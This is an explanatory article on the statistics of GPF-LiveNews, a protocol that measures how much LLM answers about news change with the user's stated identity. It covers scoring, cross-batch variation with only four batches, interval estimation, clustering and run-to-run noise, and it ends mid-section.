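# Batch-to-batch stability of bias metrics for language models, and why a low average does not show that a model is fair

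## What a sensitivity score measures

Researchers often test a large language model for social bias by sending it the same request several times, each time on behalf of a person from a different social group, and comparing the answers. A sensitivity score measures how much the answers change when only the social identity in the prompt changes. Auditors then average the scores over many requests to get a single figure for each model.

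Suppose two models both average 0.05 over four rounds of testing, each with fresh news. The first scores 0.05 every time, while the second scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10. The averages are equal, but a company that deploys the second model has much less idea how it will treat next week's news. It is unclear whether the variation comes from the model, the news or chance, and whether either average shows that a model is fair. GPF-LiveNews, a monitoring protocol from May 2026, is useful for examining these questions because it reports both the average and the variation between rounds for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

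### Swapping one identity

The general method is called counterfactual prompting. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) used it in a small study, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and opened each with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". They used two values each for age, gender and nationality, which gave eight identities and 240 prompts per model. The rest of the prompt stayed fixed, including the requested format and approximate length of the answer. Neither GPT-4 nor LLaMA-3.1-70B refused any request, so an audit that counted only refusals would have found no difference between the groups. However, GPT-4 hedged more (with words like "might" and "could") when the user was a younger man, and LLaMA's emotional tone varied more widely across the groups.

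Swapping the identity in a prompt also changes its wording, and models react to wording, so a changed answer does not by itself show that identity was the cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this with 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant. They then applied the same comparison to an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to patient demographics and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. Identity swaps can still detect real effects if they are compared with paraphrases in this way. On a different task, guessing people's occupations from short biographies, the comparison still showed a clear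 gender bias.

GPF-LiveNews makes a comparison of this sort by replacing the real identities with empty labels such as "Group A" and "Group B" and scoring the answers in the usual way. The average score was 0.023, against 0.050 with real identities, so a little under half of the usual score appears even when the labels carry no social meaning. GPF-LiveNews also tested paraphrased prompts that kept the real identities, and the average was 0.048. This indicates that the score does not depend on one particular wording of the prompt, but it does not show how far a paraphrase alone would move an answer, which is the question Yang and colleagues asked.

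### One article through the protocol

One article in GPF-LiveNews reports that the Texans scored 26 points in the fourth quarter to come back and beat the Jaguars. The protocol uses 42 identity labels across six demographic dimensions: gender and sexuality, socioeconomic position, geography, race and ethnicity, religion, and political orientation. Each prompt includes one label in the form "I am Y". The seven prompt types ask about the story's impact, its significance, the perspective of the user's community, its bearing on worldview and values, possible bias, policy or action, and emotional response. The protocol pairs every label with every prompt type, so this one article produces 42 × 7 = 294 prompts for each model.

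The scoring groups the 294 answers into response bundles. A response bundle is the set of answers that one model gives to one news item and one prompt type, across all identities in one demographic dimension. For example, the answers about the match's significance for each of the religious labels make up one bundle, and the answers about its emotional meaning for the same labels make up another. A combination of dimension and prompt type is called a cell. Six dimensions times seven prompt types gives 42 cells per news item, which matches the number of identities only by coincidence. A bundle holds seven answers on average.

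The football answers show some of what the score picks up. Several models disregarded the user's identity and said the result was "unlikely to have a direct impact". DeepSeek's answers mentioned culture, saying that football is popular in many Hispanic communities or that the comeback displays the grit of rural life. Other answers mentioned money and described the game as a break from daily stress. One answer told a Hispanic user that the story did not reinforce stereotypes about conservatives, which appears to mix up two prompts. Each of these raises the score if it makes the answers in a bundle differ, but the score does not show whether the difference came from a stereotype, a considerate adjustment or an error.

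### Two scores for each bundle

To compute the semantic score, GPF-LiveNews first turns each answer into a list of numbers with TF-IDF, which gives each word a weight that rises the more often the word occurs in that answer and falls the more common it is across the whole collection of texts. The software for this step, scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer*, scales each list to a vector length of one by default, so the cosine similarity of two answers is the sum of the products of their matching weights. Cosine distance is one minus that similarity. It is 0 for answers with the same words in the same proportions and 1 for answers with no words in common.

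For a bundle of $k$ answers with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the semantic score is the average distance over all pairs:

$$S_{\text{sem}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr)$$

With three identities there are three pairs. If the distances are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, the score is 0.15 / 3 = 0.05.

Averaging over pairs dilutes a difference that affects only one identity. If six of the seven identities in a bundle get word-for-word the same answer and the seventh gets one that lies 0.15 away, only six of the 21 pairs differ, so the score is 6 × 0.15 / 21, or about 0.043. A bundle in which all seven answers differ from one another by a harmless 0.05 scores higher. The score also doesn't show which group got the odd answer, because swapping that group with any other leaves the score unchanged.

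In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) instead measured how far each answer to a prompt with an identity was from an answer to the same scenario without one. If every identity changed the answer in the same way and by the same amount, their measure would rise while the pairwise score stayed at zero. They warned that cosine distance does not measure the quality or appropriateness of an answer, so they had a second language model judge which answer was better. They also report a standard deviation, but it measures variation across identities, not variation in a score from one batch of news to the next.

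A TF-IDF score measures meaning only loosely, although it is called "semantic". The method counts words and ignores their order, so two answers that give the same advice in different words are far apart, and an answer that repeats the user's label moves slightly away from the other answers. To check how much this matters, GPF-LiveNews recomputed the scores with a sentence encoder, a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together. Over 3,718 matched bundles, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.82. The values changed, but prompts about policy and action still had the largest differences. A value of 0.05 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other values from the same scorer.

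The second score concerns tone. Hutto and Gilbert's *VADER* (2014) presented a rule-based sentiment analyser for social media text. According to VADER's *About the Scoring*, the program adds up the positive and negative values of the words in its lexicon, adjusted by its rules, and scales the total to a compound score between −1 and +1. GPF-LiveNews computes this score for every answer in the bundle and measures the spread, mainly with the range and the mean absolute deviation. Three answers with compound scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 have a range of 0.5. Their mean is 0.3 and their average distance from it is 0.2. A model whose answers are equally negative for everyone gets zero on both measures.

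The semantic and sentiment scores can show different patterns. In the GPF-LiveNews data, the semantic averages for the six dimensions range from 0.039 for political orientation to 0.070 for gender and sexuality, while the sentiment averages all lie between 0.502 and 0.522. Changes in what models emphasised for different users varied much more across dimensions than changes in tone. The published figures for movement between batches use the semantic score, and from here on "sensitivity" on its own refers to that score.

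### From bundles to one number per model

Mean sensitivity is a model's sensitivity score averaged over all batches and cells. A batch is a set of inputs that the testers collect and run together in one monitoring round. Write $s_{b,c}$ for the semantic score of a model's bundle in batch $b$ and cell $c$. With $B$ batches of 42 cells each, the model's mean sensitivity is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{42B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_{c=1}^{42} s_{b,c}$$

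For a model with complete data in GPF-LiveNews, the overall sensitivity score is the average of 168 bundle scores, from four batches of 42 cells each. Averaging within each batch instead gives four numbers per model, and their standard deviation is the cross-batch standard deviation, or StdNews.

This average gives every cell the same weight, though their scores differ widely. Across the models in the main study, prompts about policy and action averaged 0.072, and prompts about worldview and values averaged 0.040. The most sensitive single cell, geography with policy and action, averaged about 0.09, while religion with worldview and values averaged 0.026. Some of this variation is desirable, because where a person lives affects what a new policy means for them. But mean sensitivity therefore also depends on which questions the testers choose. A protocol with three policy prompts and no worldview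 prompt would have given the same models higher scores.

The main study used four batches of BBC and Reuters news and models from three vendors. Each batch sent to one vendor's models counts as one monitoring run, which makes 12 runs. The models were accessed in March 2026 with the temperature set to 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, and at 0.2 answers vary less than they would at the settings people often use for conversation. Of the 26 models tried, three produced no usable score tables, which left 23: nine from Anthropic, seven from Google and seven from OpenAI.

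These 23 models yielded 7,456 valid scores, about 96% of the possible 7,728. The maximum is two scores for each of 42 cells, for every model in each of four batches. A score was valid if the answer was non-empty, the software could read it, and the scorer returned a finite number. The averages omit missing scores, so two models' means are not always based on exactly the same cells.

The score counts imply that each "batch" in the main study was one article. One article fills all 42 cells and gives up to 84 scores, so two would have given up to 168. The models with complete data have 336 scores, exactly four times 84. In a separate test on 41 other models, 153 pairings of a model with a news item produced 6,426 records, exactly 42 each. One table is hard to reconcile with this. It divides the 3,718 complete bundles into 1,260 on news where identity hardly matters, such as sport, and 2,458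 on news where it does, such as immigration. But the four batches contain 962, 918, 914 and 924 bundles, and no combination of whole batches adds up to 1,260. Either the bundles were sorted in some other way or the table includes something the batch counts do not. One article per batch still seems by far the most likely reading, and it would mean that a model's movement across the four batches reflects only four stories.

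### Why the testers used live news

The protocol's first three letters stand for Generalized Prompt Framework, which appeared in 2025 as part of *MonitorLLM*. That system built two knowledge graphs (networks of people, places, organisations and the relations between them) from the same live news, one with fixed rules and one with a language model, and measured how much they differed. The prompt framework added questions on behalf of different demographic, socioeconomic and political groups. The system was tested on nine models. *MonitorLLM* criticises existing evaluations for relying on fixed datasets and giving little insight into how a model changes in use.

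*Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures* (Gupta, Haque and colleagues, 2025), whose demonstration site is called MonitorLLM, gives two reasons for testing models on fresh news instead of a fixed benchmark. The questions in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well from memory. A fixed test also stays the same while vendors update their models. Using an article published that morning avoids much of the first problem if, as the paper explicitly assumes, no model has trained on it yet and a human wrote it. GPF-LiveNews is a little more cautious and notes that a search layer attached to the model may already contain even a fresh article.

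Using fresh news makes changes in a score harder to interpret. A fixed benchmark uses the same questions in March and April, so a different score suggests a change in the model or chance. In a live test, the change in questions could also explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in coverage and shifts of topic can look like anomalies when the model has done nothing unusual. They define a batch as a set of articles, $\{a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n\}$. With a large $n$, the oddities of individual stories would partly cancel out, but they can't when each batch has only one article.

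### Batches, repeated runs and serving batches

A score can change between batches, between repeated runs, and between what GPF-LiveNews calls "monitoring runs", and these terms are easy to confuse. A new batch changes the input, for example from a jobs report to a football match. A repeated run sends the same prompt again, and the difference between the answers is the noise floor. GPF-LiveNews did repeated runs for a subset of its cells. Each of its 12 "monitoring runs" is a different pairing of a batch with a vendor, so none repeats another.

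Companies that host language models save time and money by having their hardware process requests from many customers together. A serving batch is the group of requests that the hardware processes at one moment, and it has nothing to do with the test's design. An auditor who sends 294 prompts about a football match cannot see which other customers' requests the hardware processes with them, and will usually get a different grouping when sending the same prompts an hour later.

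## How the cross-batch standard deviation is estimated, and how precise it is

Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *GPF-LIVENEWS*, calculate the cross-batch standard deviation in two steps. They first average a model's 42 semantic scores within each batch, which leaves one number per batch:

$$a_b = \frac{1}{42} \sum_{c=1}^{42} s_{b,c}$$

They then take the standard deviation of the batch averages:

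$$\text{StdNews} = \operatorname{std}(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_B)$$

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of the batch averages from their mean. A low value means the model's overall sensitivity was similar for every story. Because each batch is averaged first, changes that cancel out within a batch don't affect the standard deviation. For example, if a story raises all seven geography cells by 0.02 and lowers all seven religion cells by 0.02, the batch average stays the same.

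The less steady model in the opening example had batch averages of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.05, so they differ from it by −0.03, −0.02, 0 and 0.05, and the squares of these differences sum to 0.0038. Dividing that sum by the number of batches, $n = 4$, and taking the square root gives 0.031, the spread of these four batches. Dividing by $n - 1 = 3$ instead gives 0.036, the usual estimate of the spread over all the batches the model might have received. The smaller divisor raises the estimate to correct for the four averages lying closer to their own mean than to the true mean.

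With four batches, dividing by $n$ gives a standard deviation 0.87 times the one from dividing by $n - 1$. Haque and colleagues do not say which divisor they used, and the defaults in popular Python libraries differ, with NumPy dividing by $n$ and pandas by $n - 1$. Their main text and appendix also disagree slightly. Claude-3.5-haiku has a standard deviation of 0.030 in one and 0.028 in the other, while Gemini-2.0-flash-lite goes from 0.023 to 0.024. A change of divisor would move both models' figures in the same direction, so it cannot explain the disagreement. These discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty from having only four batches.

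### How little four batches reveal

The true standard deviation, $\sigma$, is the value an auditor would get from a very large number of batches. Suppose that the batch averages are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). A 95% interval for $\sigma$ is then

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where $s$ is the estimate with divisor $n - 1$ and the two $\chi^2$ values are cut-offs from the chi-squared distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. This is the square root of the standard interval for a variance, which HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008) teaches to undergraduates. The documentation of Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, applies the same formula to the diameters of manufactured gears.

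For four batches the cut-offs are 9.35 and 0.216, so the interval runs from 0.57 to 3.73 times the estimate. Gemini-3-flash-preview, Claude-haiku-4.5, Claude-opus-4.6 and GPT-5.2 share the lowest published value, 0.004, and their true values could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.002 to 0.015. Gemini-2.5-flash has the highest published value, 0.041, and its interval runs from 0.023 to 0.153. If the published figures use the divisor $n$, all these limits rise by 15%.

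The two intervals do not overlap, so the most and least steady models seem to differ. Most comparisons are less clear. To test whether two standard deviations differ, statisticians square both, divide the larger by the smaller, and compare the ratio with a critical value from the F distribution. NIST's *Reference Tables* (2019) list these values for different sample sizes. With four batches per model, the critical value at the 5% level is 15.4. The square root of 15.4 is 3.9, so one standard deviation must be about four times the other for an auditor to tell them apart.

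The appendix to *GPF-LIVENEWS* gives standard deviations for 16 models. Of the 120 possible pairs, only about a third differ by a factor of four or more. Even Gemini-2.5-flash, at 0.041, falls just short of the fourfold difference needed to pass the test against Claude-3-haiku, at 0.011. The eight models with the lowest average sensitivity have standard deviations between 0.004 and 0.007, and four batches are too few to rank them by stability.

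The published standard deviations suggest that the 16 models are not equally stable. Bartlett's test, which compares all the standard deviations at once, gives a value of about 55, and anything above 25 is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes normal data and independent estimates. Independence is doubtful because the models received the same four stories, so their results may have risen and fallen together. A comparison that pairs the models' results story by story can account for this.

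The relative error of an estimated standard deviation falls slowly as batches are added. It is about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, which gives 41% at 4 batches, 20% at 13 and 10% at 51. At 294 prompts per article, 51 batches of one article each would take nearly 15,000 prompts per model, compared with 1,176 for four batches. The second column of the table below lists exact values for normal data from the guide to measurement uncertainty by the international metrology committee JCGM (2008). The other columns follow from the chi-squared and F distributions.

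| Batches | Relative error of the estimate | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Ratio needed to tell two models apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 0.57 to 3.73 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.83 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.76 to 1.46 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.25 | 1.3 |

Haque and colleagues have somewhat better data for other models. In their separate test of 41 models, 13 have enough records to cover all nine news items, which would reduce the relative error in the estimated standard deviation to about 25%. The published table for that test lists average scores but no standard deviations.

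### When the scores are skewed

The normal distribution fits these scores poorly because a sensitivity score cannot fall below zero. Gemini-2.5-flash has a mean of 0.073 and a standard deviation of 0.041, and a normal distribution with those values would put about 4% of batches below zero. If the standard deviation were 0.153, the upper end of the interval, about a third of batches would be below zero, so that upper limit is too high to take literally.

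The individual bundle scores are clearly skewed. Across Google's models, they average 0.056 with a standard deviation of 0.062. The scores cannot be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that a minority of high scores raise the average. Averaging 42 cells reduces some of this skew, but not when one article raises many of the cells together.

Skew distorts the estimate most when large movements are rare. Suppose a model scores 0.04 on nine stories out of ten and 0.12 on the tenth. Its true standard deviation is 0.024. An audit with four random stories has a 66% chance of missing the unusual kind and reporting a standard deviation of zero. It has a 29% chance of including exactly one and reporting 0.040. Almost no four-batch audit would come close to the right answer. When the estimate is zero, the chi-squared interval also runs from zero to zero, so it would not reveal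 the error.

Collecting more batches improves the estimate of the standard deviation, but it does not make the chi-squared interval more reliable when the data are not normal. More data would make an interval for a mean more reliable even then. The correct width of an interval for a standard deviation depends on how often extreme values occur, and the chi-squared formula assumes they occur as often as in a normal distribution.

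### Why resampling four batches does not help

Analysts who do not want to assume a normal distribution often use the bootstrap. They draw thousands of new samples from their data, with replacement, and measure how much the result varies across samples. The released files of GPF-LiveNews include bootstrap intervals.

Four batch averages are too few for a useful bootstrap interval. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives the number of distinct bootstrap samples from $n$ values, ignoring order, as $\binom{2n-1}{n}$. For four batches that is 35, so most of 10,000 draws are repeats. In the example with averages of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, the most spread-out sample has two batches at 0.02 and two at 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.046. No bootstrap interval built from these samples can extend above that value, while the chi-squared interval reaches 0.133.

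The bootstrap also makes the mean look more certain than it is. Hesterberg writes that bootstrapping "does not overcome the weakness of small samples". He shows that its standard error for a mean is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is 0.87 for four batches. He describes a British government survey on welfare fraud in which each sampling group had only two people, so the factor was $\sqrt{1/2}$ even though the whole survey was much larger.

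More recent simulations of AI evaluations support this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many ways of calculating intervals and found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow. One smoothed version did better on graded scores, but Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's evalstats package does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

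### Unstable scores also make the average uncertain

A model whose score moves a lot between batches also has a less certain average, because four other stories could have given a quite different one. The standard 95% interval for a mean over $n$ batches is

$$\bar{s} \pm t \times \frac{\text{StdNews}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. For large samples $t$ is about 1.96. For four batches it is 3.18, to allow for the fact that the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate.

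For Gemini-2.5-flash, the margin is 3.18 × 0.041 / 2 = 0.065, so the interval around its average of 0.073 runs from about 0.008 to 0.138. Gemini-3-flash-preview averages 0.031 with a standard deviation of 0.004, which gives an interval from 0.025 to 0.037. The first model's published average is more than twice the second's, but its interval contains the second's. If the standard deviation of 0.041 was computed with the divisor $n$, correcting it would put the lower limit for Gemini-2.5-flash slightly below zero, another sign that the normal distribution fits badly.

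Haque and colleagues publish 95% intervals for the three vendors' averages, such as 0.040 to 0.072 for Google's average of 0.056. They calculated these intervals from the differences between each vendor's models. All seven Google models received the same four stories, so Google's interval leaves out the uncertainty about which stories happened to be in the news. It indicates how much Google's models differ from one another, but gives little information about what the average would be next month.

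### Why 168 cells are not 168 observations

The 42 cells in a batch all concern the same article, so a model's 168 cells are not independent observations. A story about immigration may raise most of the scores in its batch at once, and asking seven types of question about it does not show how the model would treat a different story. Treating the cells as independent would make the interval for a single model much narrower. If we use the spread of Google's bundle scores, 0.062, as a stand-in for Gemini-2.5-flash, the margin would be 1.96 × 0.062 / √168, or about 0.009, instead of 0.065.

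Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended a method from the social sciences for this problem, called clustered standard errors. A cluster is a group of observations that belong together, here the cells of one batch. With $N$ cells in total, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{b} \sum_{c} \sum_{c' \neq c} (s_{b,c} - \bar{s})(s_{b,c'} - \bar{s})$$

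The first term is the ordinary squared standard error, which treats every cell as independent. The second term sums the products of the deviations from the overall mean for all pairs of cells within each batch. If both cells in a pair are above the mean, or both are below it, their product is positive and increases the standard error. If the cells in a batch are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error.

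When every batch has all 42 cells, this formula gives almost exactly the standard deviation of the batch averages (computed with divisor $n$) divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With four batches, the clustered standard error is therefore half of StdNews.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of clusters along with the number of questions. For a GPF-LiveNews model with complete data, that would be 4 clusters and 168 questions.

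With few clusters, confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors can be too narrow. Miller multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which is suitable for the hundreds of passages in a reading test. With four clusters and normal data, that "95%" interval would contain the true average only about 81% of the time. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) describe a more cautious and widely used choice, the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters, which gives the factor of 3.18 for four clusters. They also suggest recalculating an estimate with each cluster left out. In the example with averages of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, leaving out the last batch lowers the mean from 0.050 to 0.033 and the standard deviation from 0.036 to 0.015, so one story accounts for much of the apparent instability.

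Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warned more generally against using large-sample formulas for small evaluations. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent values is approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the model's true accuracy. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. When the questions came in groups, Miller's clustered formula also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave accurate intervals at every test size.

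Their full title gives the risky range as fewer than a few hundred data points, so GPF-LiveNews would fall within it even if its 168 cells were independent. The replacements they recommend are designed for right-or-wrong answers and do not apply directly to sensitivity scores. The t interval over batch averages is a simple alternative, though it also assumes the batch averages are roughly normal.

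*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing problems from few sources in real tests. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school mathematics problems made by filling in templates in different ways. When 100 problems were drawn from 100 templates, a model's score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals calculated without accounting for the templates were equally wide in both cases, and the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

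Resampling whole groups does not solve this either. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu resampled entire repositories to calculate 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true score 82% of the time with four repositories, 53% of the time with two, and never with one.

Qiu predicts the loss of precision with the design effect, a formula from survey research. It multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same group. The published figures allow a rough estimate for GPF-LiveNews. If the 42 cells varied independently with Google's spread of 0.062, batch averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.062 / √42, or 0.010. The standard deviation for Gemini-2.5-flash is 0.041, so its variance is about 18 times as large.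 By this estimate, its 168 cells hold about as much information as nine independent ones.

The same calculation for GPT-5.2, with OpenAI's spread of 0.033, gives 0.005, close to the reported 0.004, so we see no sign that its cells moved together from story to story. The comparison is crude because it uses the spread across all of a vendor's models and includes lasting differences between cells. Still, it suggests that the number of stories matters far more for some models than for others, and an auditor cannot know in advance which models those are. Adding prompt types would help much less than adding stories. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu calculates that going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

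### How missing cells create false movement

Missing cells can also change the batch average, because GPF-LiveNews leaves them out and cells differ a lot in their usual scores. Suppose a model has a batch average of 0.050 and its six policy and action cells average 0.072, as they did across the main study. If those six cells fail in one batch, the remaining 36 average (42 × 0.050 − 6 × 0.072) / 36 = 0.046. The batch average has fallen by about 0.004, as much as the smallest published standard deviations, although the model has not changed.

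If the other three batches all stay at 0.050, this gap alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.002. Losing the six worldview and values cells, which usually score only 0.040, would raise the average by nearly 0.002. Missing cells can also hide real changes between batches, for instance if a model returns empty answers to the questions where its answers would have differed most between groups. Using only the cells that are valid in every batch prevents the false changes, but it cannot recover the missing answers.

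For the 16 models with published standard deviations, missing cells are probably not an important cause. Each has at least 328 of the 336 possible scores. The least complete is Gemini-2.0-flash-lite, which lacks eight scores, or four bundles if the semantic and sentiment scores are missing together. Even if all four were policy cells from the same batch, they would shift that batch's average by about 0.004, compared with the model's standard deviation of 0.023 or 0.024.

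Most of the missing scores in the main study seem to come from a single OpenAI model. Seven OpenAI models produced scores for the first batch, but the later batches contain only about as many scores as six would produce. Variation between batches can't be measured for a model with only one batch. Dividing by $n - 1$ would mean dividing by zero, while dividing by $n$ gives a standard deviation of exactly zero, which would make the model with the least data appear the most stable. Haque and colleagues avoid this by listing standard deviations only for models with at least 300 valid scores.

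## Random variation between repeated runs of the same prompt

Sending the same 294 prompts about the same article to the same model a second time would usually produce a slightly different score, even with every cell complete. Answers for two different identities would therefore differ slightly even if identity had no effect on the model, and the sensitivity score includes this noise floor.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

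A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. GPF-LiveNews uses a temperature of 0.2, so the power is five. Suppose the two most likely words have probabilities of 50% and 40%, and many unlikely words share the rest. After rescaling, the second word still has a chance of about 25%. If the probabilities were 60% and 30%, its chance would be only about 3%. A low temperature therefore removes most of the randomness except where two words are nearly tied. Each word affects the probabilities of all the words after it, so a near-tie early in an answer can change much of the rest.

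Testers can make the random draws repeatable by setting a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of draws. Haque and colleagues list seeds as unsupported in their main settings, although their appendix says that OpenAI and Google accept them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the draws but not small numerical changes in the probabilities, so seeds would not have solved the whole problem.

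These changes come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied matrices on a graphics chip (GPU), the result for one row changed if the GPU calculated it with 2,047 other rows instead of alone. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave identical results, which is evidence against the common explanation that the GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. On a hosted service, the serving batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests, so the same prompt can get different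 probabilities at different times of day.

Rounding can change an answer even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the likeliest token. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so its choice changed. The researchers tested four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For two models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, it was just under 2 points. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

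At temperatures above zero, both rounding and random draws make outputs vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences hardly matter for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but have a significant effect between 0.2 and 0.8. Vendors could prevent these differences by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, but this slows models down. The average slowdown is about 34% with the version in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), compared with 61.5% with Thinking Machines Lab's original. An outside auditor cannot switch on this software for a hosted model.

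Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, compared local and hosted models on medical decisions at temperature zero. Three of the four models they ran on their own computer made the same decisions in all five runs. The decisions of a model hosted by Groq still differed between runs in 2.3% of comparisons, down from about 10% at a temperature of 1. Auditors of hosted models therefore have to measure variation between runs at whatever temperature they choose.

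### How the noise correction works

To measure noise, Haque and colleagues ran some prompts several times and calculated the average cosine distance between answers to the same prompt. For a bundle of $k$ identities with $R$ answers each, the noise estimate is

$$N = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g=1}^{k} \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{a<b} \bigl(1 - \cos(v_g^{(a)}, v_g^{(b)})\bigr)$$

where $v_g^{(a)}$ is the vector for answer $a$ to the prompt with identity $g$. The corrected score is the ordinary semantic score minus the noise, with negative results set to zero:

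$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{sem}} - N)$$

Subtraction is the right correction because of a property of vectors of length one. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$, the squared distance is $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so the cosine distance is exactly half the squared distance:

$$1 - \cos(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|^2$$

Let $\mu_g$ be the average of the vectors that the model would produce for identity $g$ over very many runs, and let $V_g$ be the average squared distance of a single answer from $\mu_g$. Two independent answers for the same identity each scatter around $\mu_g$, so the expected squared distance between them is $2V_g$ and the expected cosine distance is $V_g$. For two different identities $g$ and $h$, the distance between their average answers adds to the scatter:

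$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1 - \cos(v_g, v_h)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(V_g + V_h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_g - \mu_h\|^2$$

The semantic score averages this over all pairs of identities. Each identity appears in the same number of pairs, so the scatter averages out to the mean of all the $V_g$, which is what $N$ estimates. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{sem}}] = \mathbb{E}[N] + \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{g<h} \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_g - \mu_h\|^2$$

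Subtracting $N$ from the score leaves the identity effect, which is the part due to differences between the average answers. For example, a bundle might have two identities with noise of 0.010 and 0.018, and a squared distance of 0.072 between their average answers. The expected score is the average noise plus half the squared distance, or 0.014 + 0.036 = 0.050, so subtracting the average noise recovers the identity effect of 0.036. Testers who repeated only the first identity's prompt would subtract 0.010 and get 0.040, so they need repeats for every identity in the bundle. They also need to use the same TF-IDF word weights for the repeated answers as for the original ones.

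The identity effect depends on the squared differences between the groups' average answers. If every difference halved, the identity effect would fall from 0.036 to 0.009, which is less than the noise in this example. A consistent but modest difference in how a model treats two groups can therefore add very little to the score.

### Why negative results should stay in the average

When the identity effect is small, the estimated noise $N$ will sometimes exceed the measured score $S_{\text{sem}}$ by chance. Setting these negative differences to zero raises the average, because the positive errors remain. Suppose a model has no identity effect, and $S_{\text{sem}} - N$ is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. Setting the negative values to zero raises the average difference from zero to 0.004, which is twice the gap between the published averages of Gemini-3-flash-preview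 (0.031) and GPT-5.2 (0.033).

Averaging over 168 cells doesn't help, because the error has the same sign in every cell. The error shrinks as the true effect grows. With the same standard deviation, a true effect of 0.01 comes out as about 0.011, and a true effect of 0.03 is practically unchanged. The error grows as the estimates become less precise. If the standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.01, a model with no identity effect would get a corrected score of 0.008. Among models that treat all groups alike, the ones with the least precise estimates would look the most sensitive.

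Auditors can avoid this by including negative differences in the average. For their overall comparison, Haque and colleagues subtract one average from another, so cutting off individual results does not affect it.

### How much of the GPF-LiveNews score is noise

The controls in GPF-LiveNews give the following averages:

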